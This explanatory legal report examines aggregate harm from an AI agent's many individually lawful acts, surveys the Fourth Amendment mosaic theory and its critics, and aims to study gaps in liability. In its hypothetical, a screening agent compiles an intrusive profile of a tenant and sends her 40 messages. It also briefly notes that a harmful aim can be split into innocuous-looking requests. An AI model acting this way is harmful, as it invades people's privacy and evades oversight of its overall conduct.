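# Legal accountability for harms that arise only from the aggregate of an agent's actions

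## What it means for harm to exist only in the aggregate

Aggregate harm is harm caused by a set of acts, none of which is harmful enough on its own to be wrongful. Familiar examples are repeated noise from a neighbour and a month of nightly calls from the same salesman. The problem now arises with artificial intelligence because companies give long tasks to AI agents, which work toward a goal in hundreds of small steps, most of which no person looks at. To hold a company accountable for such a harm, or to write a rule that would have prevented it, one must find the wrong in the steps taken together, but most legal rules direct courts to look for it in a single step.

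In a hypothetical case, a tenant-screening company deploys an AI agent for three landlords who all want to know about the same woman. Over 30 days, the agent makes 600 look-ups about her in public sources, 200 for each landlord and 20 a day in all. It also sends her 40 polite messages. Each look-up and message is lawful. The agent then writes a profile that reveals that she has an illness, where she worships, and at what hours her home is empty. It inferred these facts from many look-ups, and no single one revealed them. She suffers as a result, but if her lawyer examined the 640 look-ups and messages one at a time, the lawyer would find none that wronged her.

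### Additive, combined and pattern harm

The messages and the profile harm her in different ways. The harm from the messages is additive, meaning that each one adds a little of the same harm until the total is too much. One lorry passing a bedroom window at night makes a small noise, but sixty from the same depot keep the person inside awake all night. Forty polite messages in a month may likewise wear a person down, though no single message would be worth complaining about. Additive harm at least varies along a single scale, so the argument is about where to set the limit.

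The profile is a combined harm, in which different acts together produce a result that none of them produces alone. An employer, an age and a hobby may each fit thousands of people, but all three together may fit only one. Counting the acts helps less here, because five look-ups of the right sort may reveal what five thousand others would not. An experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) comes close to the tenant's situation. The researchers took online profiles whose owners they could already identify and removed direct identifiers, such as personal web addresses and social media handles. They left in institutions, demographic details, interests and the names of connected people, because they considered these too broad to identify anyone alone. They then gave an AI agent a description of each person and had it search the web, compare sources and work out who the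 person was. Agents were able to do this without help.

Pattern harm becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, gives the example of a video platform that screens uploads with a machine-learning tool. Among similar videos, the tool rejects those by Black creators about 20% more often. No creator can show that bias caused the rejection of a particular video, partly because two tools that are both neutral across the whole group may still disagree about that video. The tenant's case contains no pattern harm as it stands, because it concerns one person. Such a harm would appear if someone compared the company's files on thousands of tenants and found, say, that the agent investigated people with foreign names more deeply.

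These three names are this report's own, and courts do not use them. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Pattern harm fits the definition least well, because some of the rejected creators did suffer discrimination, each in a single decision. But no rejection looks wrongful on its own and nobody can tell which ones were, so a plaintiff is in much the same position as if none had been.

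### One actor's many acts

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit invented two cases that separate problems people often treat as one. In the first, as the New Statesman retells it, each torturer has one victim and turns that victim's dial a thousand times. No single turn is bad, but after a thousand the victim feels the change. In the second, which *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”* (Sanchez 2014) quotes in Parfit's words, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns the dial once on every victim's machine. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

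A prosecutor can answer the first kind of torturer by pointing to everything that torturer did to the victim. This answer fails against the second kind, because even all of one torturer's acts taken together make no difference that a victim could feel. The prosecutor would have to blame each torturer for a share in what the group did, which takes a further argument.

AI agents raise both problems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) deals with the second, harm from the collective actions of many agents, where no single agent may be fully responsible. It points to company law, which assigns liability to the firm and not to its individual employees, as a model for treating a group as one entity. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) surveys the threats that arise when agents interact, and is also mostly about the second problem.

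This section concerns the first problem, one agent's many acts. One company gave the agent its task and could have stopped it, so a court can ask whether there is any blame without first dividing it among strangers. The remaining question is whether to count the acts together. Courts ought to find this version easier, and a legal system that cannot handle it has little hope of handling agents with a thousand separate owners. The tenant's case still fits this version despite the three landlords, because a single company's agent did everything. Having three landlords does make the full number of look-ups harder to see, since a landlord who looks only at the work done for that landlord sees 200, a third of the total.

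### What an AI agent changes

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes along the way, and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. Such actions include creating files, doing things on the web and delegating work to other agents. A chatbot mostly produces text. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the agents in use, chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. So when an agent causes harm, there may be no human choice at the last step for a court to examine.

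Usually one company, the developer, builds the model or the agent, and another, the deployer, uses the agent for itself or its clients. The screening company is a deployer.

People could always snoop on or pester someone through a series of individually harmless acts, but the labour involved largely held them back. A clerk who spent five minutes on each of the 600 look-ups would need 50 hours, more than a working week, and few landlords would pay for that to vet one tenant. In the deanonymization experiment, the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile. At that price, a company can do the same to every applicant. Lawmakers who left each look-up unregulated were relying, perhaps without noticing, on the expense of making hundreds of them.

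Speed matters for another reason. The clerk, somewhere around the hundredth page about one woman's life, would probably notice what the work was turning into, and might mention it to somebody. An agent can finish before anyone at the company has read a line of its output, and the only thing an employee may ever see is the finished profile. (Whether the agent itself would stop depends on how its developer trained it and what the deployer told it to do, which is a thin safeguard for the tenant.)

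A company can also run many copies of the same agent at once, each handling only a fraction of the work. Wilf-Townsend observes that one AI tool may do what once took dozens or hundreds of people, and that a negligently designed algorithm could affect thousands of patients, whereas a doctor is negligent toward one at a time. Where several agents work together, Casper and colleagues list among the hazards aggregate harms that compound through shared components and feedback loops. None of this requires ill will, but someone with a forbidden aim can also split it into requests that each look harmless. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list judging such a sequence as a whole as an unsolved research problem.

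### Why rules about single acts leave a gap

A tort is a civil wrong, an act or omission for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The most familiar kind is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty, such as the reasonable care that drivers owe to pedestrians, and breached it, perhaps by looking at a phone instead of the road. She must also prove that she suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise and that the breach caused it. This means that the damage would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection was direct enough to hold the defendant responsible. If she succeeds, the court awards compensation, which can cover pain and suffering as well as bills, and in egregious cases it may add a sum to punish the defendant.

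The tenant would struggle to prove breach, because her lawyer must point to conduct that fell short of what the company owed her, and any stranger could lawfully have done each look-up. The best candidate for a single wrongful act is the writing of the profile, and a court might well treat that as the breach. But the profile contained only conclusions drawn from lawful findings, so a judge who condemned it while approving every step toward it would already have begun to judge the steps together. Treating the profile as the breach would still leave out the 40 messages, which no single document collects. Her lawyer would also have trouble showing that any one look-up caused the harm, since she would probably have suffered just as much without it.

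Other doctrines relieve a plaintiff of some of this burden, but they still require a defect or a tort. Under strict liability, a person injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without proving negligence. She must still prove a defect, and an agent that made 600 lawful look-ups because its task called for them may not have one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues see the same obstacle in attacks that combine several AI models, none of which departs from its specification. An employer may likewise be liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, but the plaintiff must show that an employee committed one.

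*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) treats liability and regulation as two means of controlling accident risks. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) distinguishes them by timing. Safety standards and fees govern an activity before an accident occurs, while exposure to a lawsuit works through the consequences that follow one. For the tenant, liability would mean damages after she had been harmed. Regulation might limit how much a screening company may gather about one person and penalize it for exceeding that limit, even if nobody was harmed. But acting early does not close the gap by itself, because a rule that only describes a permitted look-up allows the six-hundredth as readily as the first.

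Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that when harms are spread over time, or are statistical and visible only across a whole population, a victim has no individual instance that supports a claim. They are discussing agents that belong to different principals (the people or firms on whose behalf the agents act), and they present this as one of several ways in which multiple agents make an unsettled area of law worse. But the same problem can arise with a single principal, as it does for the tenant, who has only one company to sue but no individual instance on which to base a claim.

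Wilf-Townsend finds a similar gap in the law where there are many victims. Suppose that a company unlawfully trains a language model on the books of many minor authors, and that they sue for the profits it made from their work. Removing any one author's book would not make the model perform worse, so no author can claim a share, even though removing all the books would leave the model not worth selling. Wilf-Townsend notes that American law generally has no doctrine of "emergent liability" that would let the group recover when no member has a valid claim. The authors can at least bring a class action, a lawsuit that joins many people's claims, and use it to argue for a new rule. A class action would do little for the tenant, who is one person and needs a way to join many acts into one claim.

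This gap is different from the better-known problems with AI and the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it uncertain whether existing liability frameworks can deal with AI harms, because the harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. Both difficulties are real, but the tenant's lawyer would still have to find a breach even with a perfect record of all 600 look-ups and a company that admitted to every one.

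*Acting with AI* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that the harm comes from a course of interaction between human and AI over time, not from one decision by one actor, and that tort law already has the concepts to handle this. It proposes that courts ask at what point events departed from what the human had authorised. This test would work well for an agent that is told to check a rental history and breaks into an email account. It works less well in the tenant's case, because the agent gathered its information gradually. It may have gone beyond "screening" once it had her place of worship, but nobody could identify the look-up at which it exceeded its task.

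There are still good reasons to judge each act separately. A person can check a single act against a rule before doing it. That becomes much harder if later events can make a lawful act part of a wrong. A court that considers acts together must also decide which ones to include and how far back to go. American judges and scholars have argued over these issues for years in the context of police surveillance, where the "mosaic theory" holds that acts that are not searches individually can together amount to a search.

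## Deciding whether to judge acts singly or together: the mosaic theory

American courts have faced this choice in cases about police surveillance. An officer doesn't need a warrant to watch a suspect drive to a shop. Whether an officer needs one to record every drive for a month may depend on whether the judge considers the drives separately or together. Judges have usually taken the sequential approach, which asks whether each step in an investigation was a search. If no step was, the police have not searched anybody, however many steps they took. Supporters of the mosaic theory want courts to ask whether the whole month of recording was a search.

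### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". To carry out a search, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. If what they want to do does not count as a search, the Amendment leaves them free to do it to anyone.

For most of American history, courts looked for a physical intrusion to decide whether there had been a search. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping telephone wires in the street was not a search, because nobody had entered the defendants' premises. It abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. According to Justia's *The Interest Protected*, courts now usually start from a two-part test that Justice Harlan proposed in *Katz*. The person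 must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. The first part now matters little, and most disputes are about the second. Harlan later pointed out that people's expectations largely reflect the laws they live under, and the Court has noted that the government could not abolish privacy at home by announcing that it would enter houses without warrants.

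One of two rules limiting the privacy a person can reasonably expect concerns exposure to the public. *Katz* excluded from protection whatever a person "knowingly exposes to the public", and the Court later applied the idea to rubbish bags left at the kerb, which any passer-by could have opened. But *Katz* also recognised that what a person tries to keep private may be protected even in a place open to the public. The two statements are compatible, but lawyers on both sides of the mosaic debate can quote the opinion.

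The other rule is the third-party doctrine, under which people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a Supreme Court case about phone records, Chief Justice Roberts traced the doctrine to two older decisions. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators looking into tax evasion had subpoenaed several months of a man's cancelled cheques, deposit slips and bank statements. The Court reasoned that these were the banks' own business records, and that a customer takes the risk that a bank will pass on what it knows. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials, because callers give them to the phone company. It did not help either defendant that investigators had obtained a series of records rather than just one.

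*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that the two rules together leave most government data mining outside the Amendment. It gives the example of an algorithm that flags a man who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and has emailed someone in Lebanon. An agent then pulls his bank records, purchases, browsing history and call records. The man turns out to be a farmer asking his uncle for advice. By then the agent also knows his religion and that he is having an affair, though nothing the agent did may count as a search under the Amendment.

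### From one car journey to 127 days of phone records

The modern argument begins with the Supreme Court case *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon container of chloroform that he was about to buy. They followed the container by eye and by radio as it was moved to another car and driven into Wisconsin. When the driver began making evasive manoeuvres, the officers stopped following him, and they also lost the signal. About an hour later, a monitor in a helicopter picked up the signal near a secluded cabin, where the police eventually found a drug laboratory.

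The Court held that using the beeper to follow one container on one journey was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows his route, stops and destination to anyone who looks, and police following by car could have seen them all. The cabin's owner, Leroy Knotts, had objected that such a ruling would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. The Court replied that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, there would be time enough to decide whether different principles applied.

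Twenty-two years later the FBI and the Washington police were investigating Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner suspected of dealing cocaine. They had a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove, but they installed it a day late and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply. The government therefore had to argue that it had not needed a warrant. For 28 days the tracker reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The data connected Jones to a house containing 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash, and he received a life sentence.

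The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed Jones's conviction in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), a case named after his co-defendant. Judge Ginsburg's opinion gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not settle the matter, which the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Privacy Expectations in the Use of GPS Tracking Devices* (2010) summarises. The first was that Jones had not actually exposed a month of movements to the public, because the likelihood that anyone would observe them all was "effectively nil". The second was that he had not exposed them "constructively" either, meaning that the law should not treat them all as exposed just because each journey was, since the whole reveals more than the sum of its parts.

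Ginsburg took the word "mosaic" from an argument that the government had often made to justify withholding documents that look harmless. In a passage that the blog emptywheel reproduces, the judge cited a 1985 case about CIA secrecy, in which the Supreme Court had accepted that something trivial to an uninformed reader may matter greatly to someone "who has a broad view of the scene". Judge Williams recalled in another case that the FBI's director, William Webster, had published an article on the "mosaic theory" in 1982, which described a test called Operation Mosaic and discussed seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. The government was thus poorly placed to call the idea absurd when a defendant used it. The two uses differ, however, because an agency that withholds a document is guessing at what an adversary might piece together, whereas in Jones's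 case the police had already pieced the information together and used the result at trial.

The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, with four judges dissenting. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed the result, but Justice Scalia's majority opinion avoided the mosaic argument. Scalia reasoned that the police had physically occupied private property, the Jeep, to gather information, which would have been a search when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. By that reasoning, even a single day of tracking would have been a search.

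Five justices did address the month of tracking, in two separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought that relatively short monitoring on public streets was consistent with reasonable expectations of privacy, but that longer GPS monitoring in most investigations was not. He did not say where the line fell, only that the police had "surely" crossed it before the end of four weeks. Justice Sotomayor agreed about longer monitoring, and would have asked whether people reasonably expect the government to record and aggregate their movements so that it can learn their politics, religion and sexual habits more or less at will. She also doubted whether the third-party doctrine still made sense when people disclose so much to companies while running ordinary errands.

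The Court had to decide the issue in *Carpenter*. A man arrested over a string of shop robberies in Michigan and Ohio gave the FBI some of his accomplices' phone numbers, and prosecutors then obtained orders for the phone records of Timothy Carpenter and other suspects. The carriers' records showed which cell sites Carpenter's phone had used at the start and end of its calls. They gave 12,898 location points over 127 days, about 101 a day, and placed the phone near four of the robberies. To get the orders, prosecutors only had to show reasonable grounds for thinking the records were relevant to the investigation, a much lower standard than probable cause.

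By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that obtaining the records was a search. Roberts wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements" and declined to extend the third-party doctrine to records this revealing. A phone logs its position without its owner doing anything except switching it on, so the owner does not share that information in any ordinary sense. The Court held that seven days of records were enough, a figure taken from an order that asked Sprint for seven days of records and produced two. The Court left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search, and said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

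These opinions contain three arguments for judging the observations together. The judges tend to combine them, but each can fail even if the others hold.

### No stranger would see the whole

Ginsburg was right that nobody would have watched all of Jones's journeys, and Chief Judge Sentelle, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010), did not deny it. Sentelle objected that a journey on a public road is still public even if no one person saw all the other journeys. He also asked how unlikely continued observation must be before something public becomes private.

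Applying Ginsburg's test to *Knotts* strengthens the objection. No stranger would have followed the chloroform through a change of cars and across a state line to a cabin in the woods. Even the police, who were trying to follow it, lost it. If a negligible chance of being observed makes a set of movements private, then a single long drive is often private, and *Knotts* was wrong. The Court in *Knotts* asked what an observer could have seen, not how likely it was that anyone would be there to see it. A court that considers this likelihood only when there are many journeys needs to explain why it doesn't do so for a single journey.

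One possible reason is that people accept the risk of brief observation but do not expect prolonged tracking. Alito's opinion depends on something like this claim, which surveys can test. In *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory* (2016), Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz surveyed a representative sample of American adults about police location tracking of varying lengths. For most respondents, the length made little difference. Most people who thought long tracking violated their expectations thought the same of short tracking, and most who were untroubled by short tracking were also untroubled by long tracking.

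This makes it harder to defend a line between short and long tracking as a description of what Americans expect, but it does not show that the police should be free to track people for a month. Respondents who objected to tracking of any length could cite the same survey in favour of protection from the first day. The survey also did not measure how much a month of tracking reveals, which respondents may never have had reason to consider. "Reasonable" in the *Katz* test is partly a judgment about what people are entitled to expect, so no survey could settle the legal question alone.

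### The whole reveals what the parts do not

*Much Ado about Mosaics*, by the legal scholar Priscilla Smith (2013), quotes Ginsburg's explanation of what a long record adds: what a person does repeatedly, what the person does not do, and which things the person does together. An observer learns almost nothing from one trip to a chemist, but a trip every Thursday, always straight after a visit to the same hospital, suggests a course of treatment. It is also informative if the trips stop.

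Sentelle allowed that the whole might reveal more than the parts but did not see how that could create a right to privacy. He reasoned that since *Knotts*, the reasonable expectation of privacy in any one movement on the highway has been zero, and "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the information in a set of journeys is the total of the information in each one, which it is not. A hundred recorded journeys form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has features that neither journey has alone, such as which came first and how long afterwards the other followed. Most pairs are worthless to an investigator, but a few may be what the investigator was looking for.

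This reply does not address another part of Sentelle's argument, that a set of facts does not deserve legal protection merely because it reveals more than the facts do singly. A good detective also learns things from public facts that nobody else noticed, and courts have never called that a search. In *Carpenter* the government argued that the records placed the phone only within a wedge-shaped area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, so any precise conclusion was the investigators' own deduction. Roberts answered that the Court had already rejected, in an earlier case, the idea that "inference insulates a search". So the police cannot escape the Amendment merely because they had to reason their way to the private fact. Holding that reasoning from unprotected facts can itself produce a search goes further, and needs some other support.

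The factual claim is easier to defend. *When Enough is Enough*, an article by Steven Bellovin and co-authors on location tracking and machine learning, traces the mosaic theory to the observation that even innocuous-looking data reveals more in bulk than piece by piece. Over time, they write, separate units of surveillance data can be processed into a picture of someone's habits and relationships. The harm of long surveillance lies in that picture, so a court that examines only the collection of each unit overlooks the harm.

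A court cannot tell from that observation how much data is too much. The answer would depend partly on the software used to process it, since a better program may need less data to reach the same conclusion. A limit of a fixed number of days could seem safe when a court sets it but be too generous to the police a few years later.

The number of days may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed fifteen months of mobile phone data for one and a half million people, with each person's location recorded by the hour and to the nearest antenna. They picked a few points at random from one person's record and checked whether anybody else's record contained the same ones. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people, which suggests that a short record can be a mosaic too.

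An investigator who uses four points to single out a person's record still needs another source to attach a name to it before the rest of the record reveals much about that person's life. The police in *Jones* and *Carpenter* knew whom they were tracking from the start, so the experiment has little bearing on what they learned. It matters more for databases that a company describes as anonymous.

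A simpler difficulty is that some parts are revealing on their own. Sotomayor quoted a New York court's list of trips whose private nature "takes little imagination to conjure", among them visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer. One such trip discloses more than a month of commuting does. Priscilla Smith argues on this ground that the mosaic theory is incomplete. In her view, aggregation does not always invade privacy, while monitoring that uncovers a single public act may invade it seriously. A court that counts observations without looking at what they reveal would therefore find invasions of privacy where there are none and miss serious ones.

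### Cheap technology removes a practical limit

Alito wrote in *Jones* that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car continuously for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. A GPS tracker can do this cheaply. In *Carpenter* the Supreme Court added that phone records let the police reconstruct a person's past movements. Carriers kept these records on everyone for up to five years, so investigators did not need to have suspected the person at the time.

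Unlike the improbability of observation, this argument explains why *Knotts* and *Jones* might deserve different answers. The beeper saved the Minnesota officers some effort, but they still needed cars, a helicopter and a reason to spend a day on one drum of chemicals. The tracker on Jones's Jeep required almost no personnel. The Harvard Law Review note *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* makes a related point about the sequential approach. Judging each step separately may have been sensible when every step took significant police resources, which limited the number of steps, but the note calls the method "hopelessly outdated" for an investigation that effortlessly combines thousands of tiny searches.

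The Court had rejected a version of the argument in *Knotts*, saying that it had never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality. Scalia raised the same difficulty in *Jones*. The Court's past decisions suggested that a team of officers could lawfully have watched Jones for four weeks, and if so, it seems odd that the police would break the law by learning the same things for less money. The difficulty also shows in Alito's opinion, which left open whether long tracking would be acceptable for "extraordinary offenses", since the police might have done it with older methods. Scalia objected that no precedent made the existence of a search depend on the crime under investigation.

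Another problem is that expectations change. Alito acknowledged that people may come to accept a loss of privacy in exchange for convenience, or because they see it as inevitable. If the law protects only the privacy people expect, that protection will gradually disappear as a technology becomes cheap and familiar. Since a 2001 case about thermal imaging of a house, the Court has repeatedly said that it must preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Amendment was adopted. This gives judges a fixed baseline, but they must estimate how much privacy people once had only because spying was expensive.

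This argument seems the hardest of the three to dismiss, and it depends least on mosaics. A device that makes surveillance nearly free is dangerous from its first use, because the police can point it at anyone. Priscilla Smith reads both *Jones* concurrences this way, as objections to the sudden loss of a privacy that people had taken for granted "because it was expensive to invade". *A Shattered Looking Glass*, a law review article on the theory's merits and defects, reaches a similar conclusion. It credits the theory with exposing a quantitative side of privacy but recommends meeting its practical difficulties by regulating technologies capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. A court could apply such a rule by looking at what a tool can do, without adding up what the police had done with it.

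### Strong and weak forms of the theory

Arguments about the mosaic theory often involve two different claims. *A Shattered Looking Glass* defines the strong form, which holds that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in a certain quantity of information even when they have none in any of its parts. On the weak form, quantity is one of several factors a court weighs in deciding whether something was a search. A judge who accepts only the weak form can still believe that each part carries a small privacy interest, which justifies legal protection only when combined with other factors, such as sensitivity or secrecy.

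*Maynard* is close to a pure example of the strong form. Sentelle read it as conceding that Jones had no reasonable expectation of privacy in any one piece of the GPS data, and as holding that he acquired one through the total. The remark about zeros is therefore a strong objection to *Maynard*, but it would do little damage to the weak form, which does not have to treat each part as worth zero. The strong form also needs a threshold at which unprotected facts become a protected whole. Scalia was asking for that threshold when he raised the cases of a two-day watch on a seller of stolen electronics and a six-month watch on a suspected terrorist. Orin Kerr, the theory's best-known critic, has stressed how hard it is to supply one.

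*Carpenter* is harder to classify. The phrase "the whole of their physical movements" comes from the strong form, and the seven-day figure looks like a threshold. But Roberts also relied on how intimate the records were, how cheaply the police could get them, how far back they went and how little choice a phone's owner had about creating them. The Court declined to say that fewer than seven days would be free of constitutional scrutiny, so it never held that the parts were unprotected. The decision is easier to defend as the weak form, though a lawyer could reasonably cite it for either.

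Lower courts had already disagreed about what the *Jones* concurrences meant. Justia quotes federal trial judges in Maryland and Arizona who thought five justices now accepted that surveillance over time could implicate a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland read Alito's concurrence more narrowly, concluding that it did not apply to information a third party had collected, whatever the quantity. Two years later, in *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court rejected that position for phone location records but expressly declined to address other business records that might incidentally reveal a person's location.

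The difference between the two forms matters for the tenant whom the screening company investigated. The weak form would help her if each of the 600 look-ups were a minor intrusion that became worse when combined with the others. But each look-up is assumed to have been entirely innocent, so her lawyer needs the strong form, which is more contested.

Her case also differs from *Jones* and *Carpenter* in the kind of information involved. In each of those cases the police collected one type of data, so the justices could measure it in days. The agent's look-ups drew on many public sources. The Harvard Law Review note warns that *Jones* offers little guidance for an investigation that mixes several methods, because the justices asked how much of a single type of information the police could analyse. It adds that removing one source may achieve little, since investigators can reconstruct much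 the same picture from email, browsing history or card payments. A limit on the number of days of location data would not have protected the tenant.

### Why the theory gives the tenant no claim

None of this would give her a legal ground to sue the screening company, even if a court adopted the strong form, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government. Its basic purpose, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Carpenter*, is to protect people against arbitrary invasions "by governmental officials", and a private company that builds a profile for three landlords is not acting for the government. If the police obtained the profile from the company, she might have an argument against the police, but a claim against the company would have to rest on other law, such as the private law of privacy or a statute.

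Her lawyer could still use the same reasoning, and argue that no stranger would have made 600 look-ups about one woman in a month. The lawyer could add that the profile disclosed things that no single look-up contained, and that the agent removed the labour cost that would once have deterred the company. The company would answer, as Sentelle did, that a stranger could have made each look-up and that nobody has a right to prevent others from drawing conclusions.

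A screening company would also have an argument that the police did not have, because much of the concern in the *Jones* and *Carpenter* opinions is about the power of the state. Sotomayor feared that cheap tracking would change the relationship between citizen and government, and that people who knew the government might be watching would be less willing to speak and associate freely. A screening company can cause a person to lose a home, which is serious, but it cannot arrest anyone. A judge who found the mosaic argument persuasive against the police might reasonably want a separate justification before applying it to a business.

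The mosaic theory does not cover the 40 messages. It concerns what an observer learns by putting facts together, and the company learned nothing by sending polite messages. The messages harmed the tenant because there were so many of them, so even a court that accepted the theory would need a different reason to count them as one act.

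## Drawing the line: why critics say the mosaic theory cannot be administered

A judge can accept that a month of tracking reveals more than a day of it and still be unable to tell a detective when to get a warrant. A rule is administrable if courts, police and companies can apply it consistently and know in advance what it requires. Kerr (2012) argued in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that the theory fails this test and that courts should reject it. Only a handful of courts had tried to apply the theory by then, so most of his warnings were predictions. Some of them can now be checked against the hundreds of decisions since *Carpenter*.

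### What depends on the single step

The sequential approach identifies which act was a search, and courts can then apply their other rules to that act. Suppose an officer in a flat moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down. A court treats these as two events and finds that moving the stereo was the search. It can then ask whether the officer had a good enough reason to move the stereo, whether a warrant covered that room, and whether the prosecution's evidence came from moving it. To answer these questions, the court needs an act with a place and a time. A month of surveillance has no single place and no obvious moment at which it became a search, so Kerr expected that courts would have to write a second set of rules alongside the existing ones.

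The article sorts the questions those rules would have to resolve into four groups. Courts would need a test for when a mosaic exists, a way to decide which acts to group, a standard for when a mosaic search is reasonable, and a remedy for unreasonable ones. Kerr objected partly to the number of questions. He also argued that the Amendment's text and history gave little help with many of them, and that surveillance technology would probably change before judges had worked through them.

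### Telling a mosaic from a heap of facts

The judges who favoured the theory in *Maynard* and *Jones* used different tests. Ginsburg asked what a stranger could have seen, Alito asked what people expect of the police when they investigate that sort of crime, and Sotomayor asked what the government could learn more or less at will. These tests can conflict. If advertisers began tracking every car, strangers could see far more, which would weaken a suspect's case under Ginsburg's test. But the government could then buy the advertisers' data, which would strengthen the suspect's case under Sotomayor's test.

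Kerr doubts that Alito's test can work, because few people know how detectives spend their time. Many get their ideas about police work from television, so everyone's constitutional protection could shrink if a popular drama showed hardworking officers with advanced technology, or grow if it showed lazy ones.

The mosaic theory also leaves unclear whether the Fourth Amendment applies if the police gather a great deal of information about a man but never put it into one database, or put it there and never analyse it. Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated only the gathering. But Alito wrote of police who "monitor and catalog" movements, and Sotomayor of movements "recorded and aggregated", which suggests that the later steps matter too. If they do, courts must decide whether the Amendment applies when a private company collects the data and the police only analyse it.

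*The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, Tokson's 2020 reply to Kerr, argues that courts can take quantity into account without any theory of mosaics. Tokson thinks that the amount of data, the intimacy of what the police examined and the cost of the surveillance have probably influenced Fourth Amendment outcomes since *Katz* in 1967, and that *Carpenter* made this plainer. But Tokson rejects a version of the theory in which courts would add up everything the government knows about a person from every source. Under that version, checking a man's utility records might become a search because officials already knew that he saw a podiatrist and ate pretzels.

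This is a good answer to the charge that judges cannot reason about quantity at all, but it helps a detective less. If quantity is one factor among several, a detective with four days of records still has to guess how a judge will weigh it against the others.

### How to count time

Kerr's best puzzles are about how to group observations. Police might leave a GPS tracker on a car for 28 days but program it to record the car's position for only one hour a day. A court could count that as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. If the tracker instead recorded only at midnight on the first of each month, a month's use would yield a single observation.

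Interruptions cause similar trouble. Suppose the Supreme Court sets the limit at seven days. The police track a suspect for five days, give up, then reopen the case a few years later and track the same suspect for three more. They have conducted a search if the first five days still count toward the total, but the theory doesn't specify how quickly old observations stop counting.

A legislature could draw the lines itself. In *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, Slobogin (2012) proposed a model statute that sets different requirements for surveillance of different lengths, with dividing points that include 20 minutes and 48 hours. Kerr calls this the closest any scholar had come to answering the questions, but objects that it is a proposal for legislation and leaves the constitutional theory as vague as before. That is true, but it also narrows the objection,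 because Kerr himself counts the ability to draw arbitrary lines as an advantage of Congress. The question "why 48 hours and not 47?" is therefore a problem mainly when judges have to answer it. The legislature would still have to specify whether the statute counts hours recorded or hours elapsed, but it could do so in one sentence.

The highest court in Massachusetts drew such a line without waiting for a statute. *Masterpiece or Mess* (Fairbanks, 2021), a survey of decisions after *Carpenter*, reports that the court lets police obtain up to six hours of a phone's stored location records without a warrant but requires one for anything longer. The court emphasised the value of a bright line but never explained why it chose six hours. It also confined the rule to records that a phone company creates when a customer makes or receives a call. The court held that making a phone report its live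 position even once is a search under the state constitution, because the owner has done nothing to produce the signal.

### When time is the wrong measure

License-plate readers are cameras that record passing plates in a searchable database. A day of records from a thousand cameras may reveal far more about a driver's movements than a month of records from one. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the Massachusetts court therefore had to consider how many cameras there were and where they stood. Wilson's 2021 survey, *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps*, reports that the court thought consulting the records of a system with "enough cameras in enough locations" could be a search. The police had used only four cameras, on the ends of two bridges, which showed little more than when the suspect entered or left Cape Cod. The court held that this was not a search, and said it could not specify how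 detailed a picture of the suspect's movements would have made it one.

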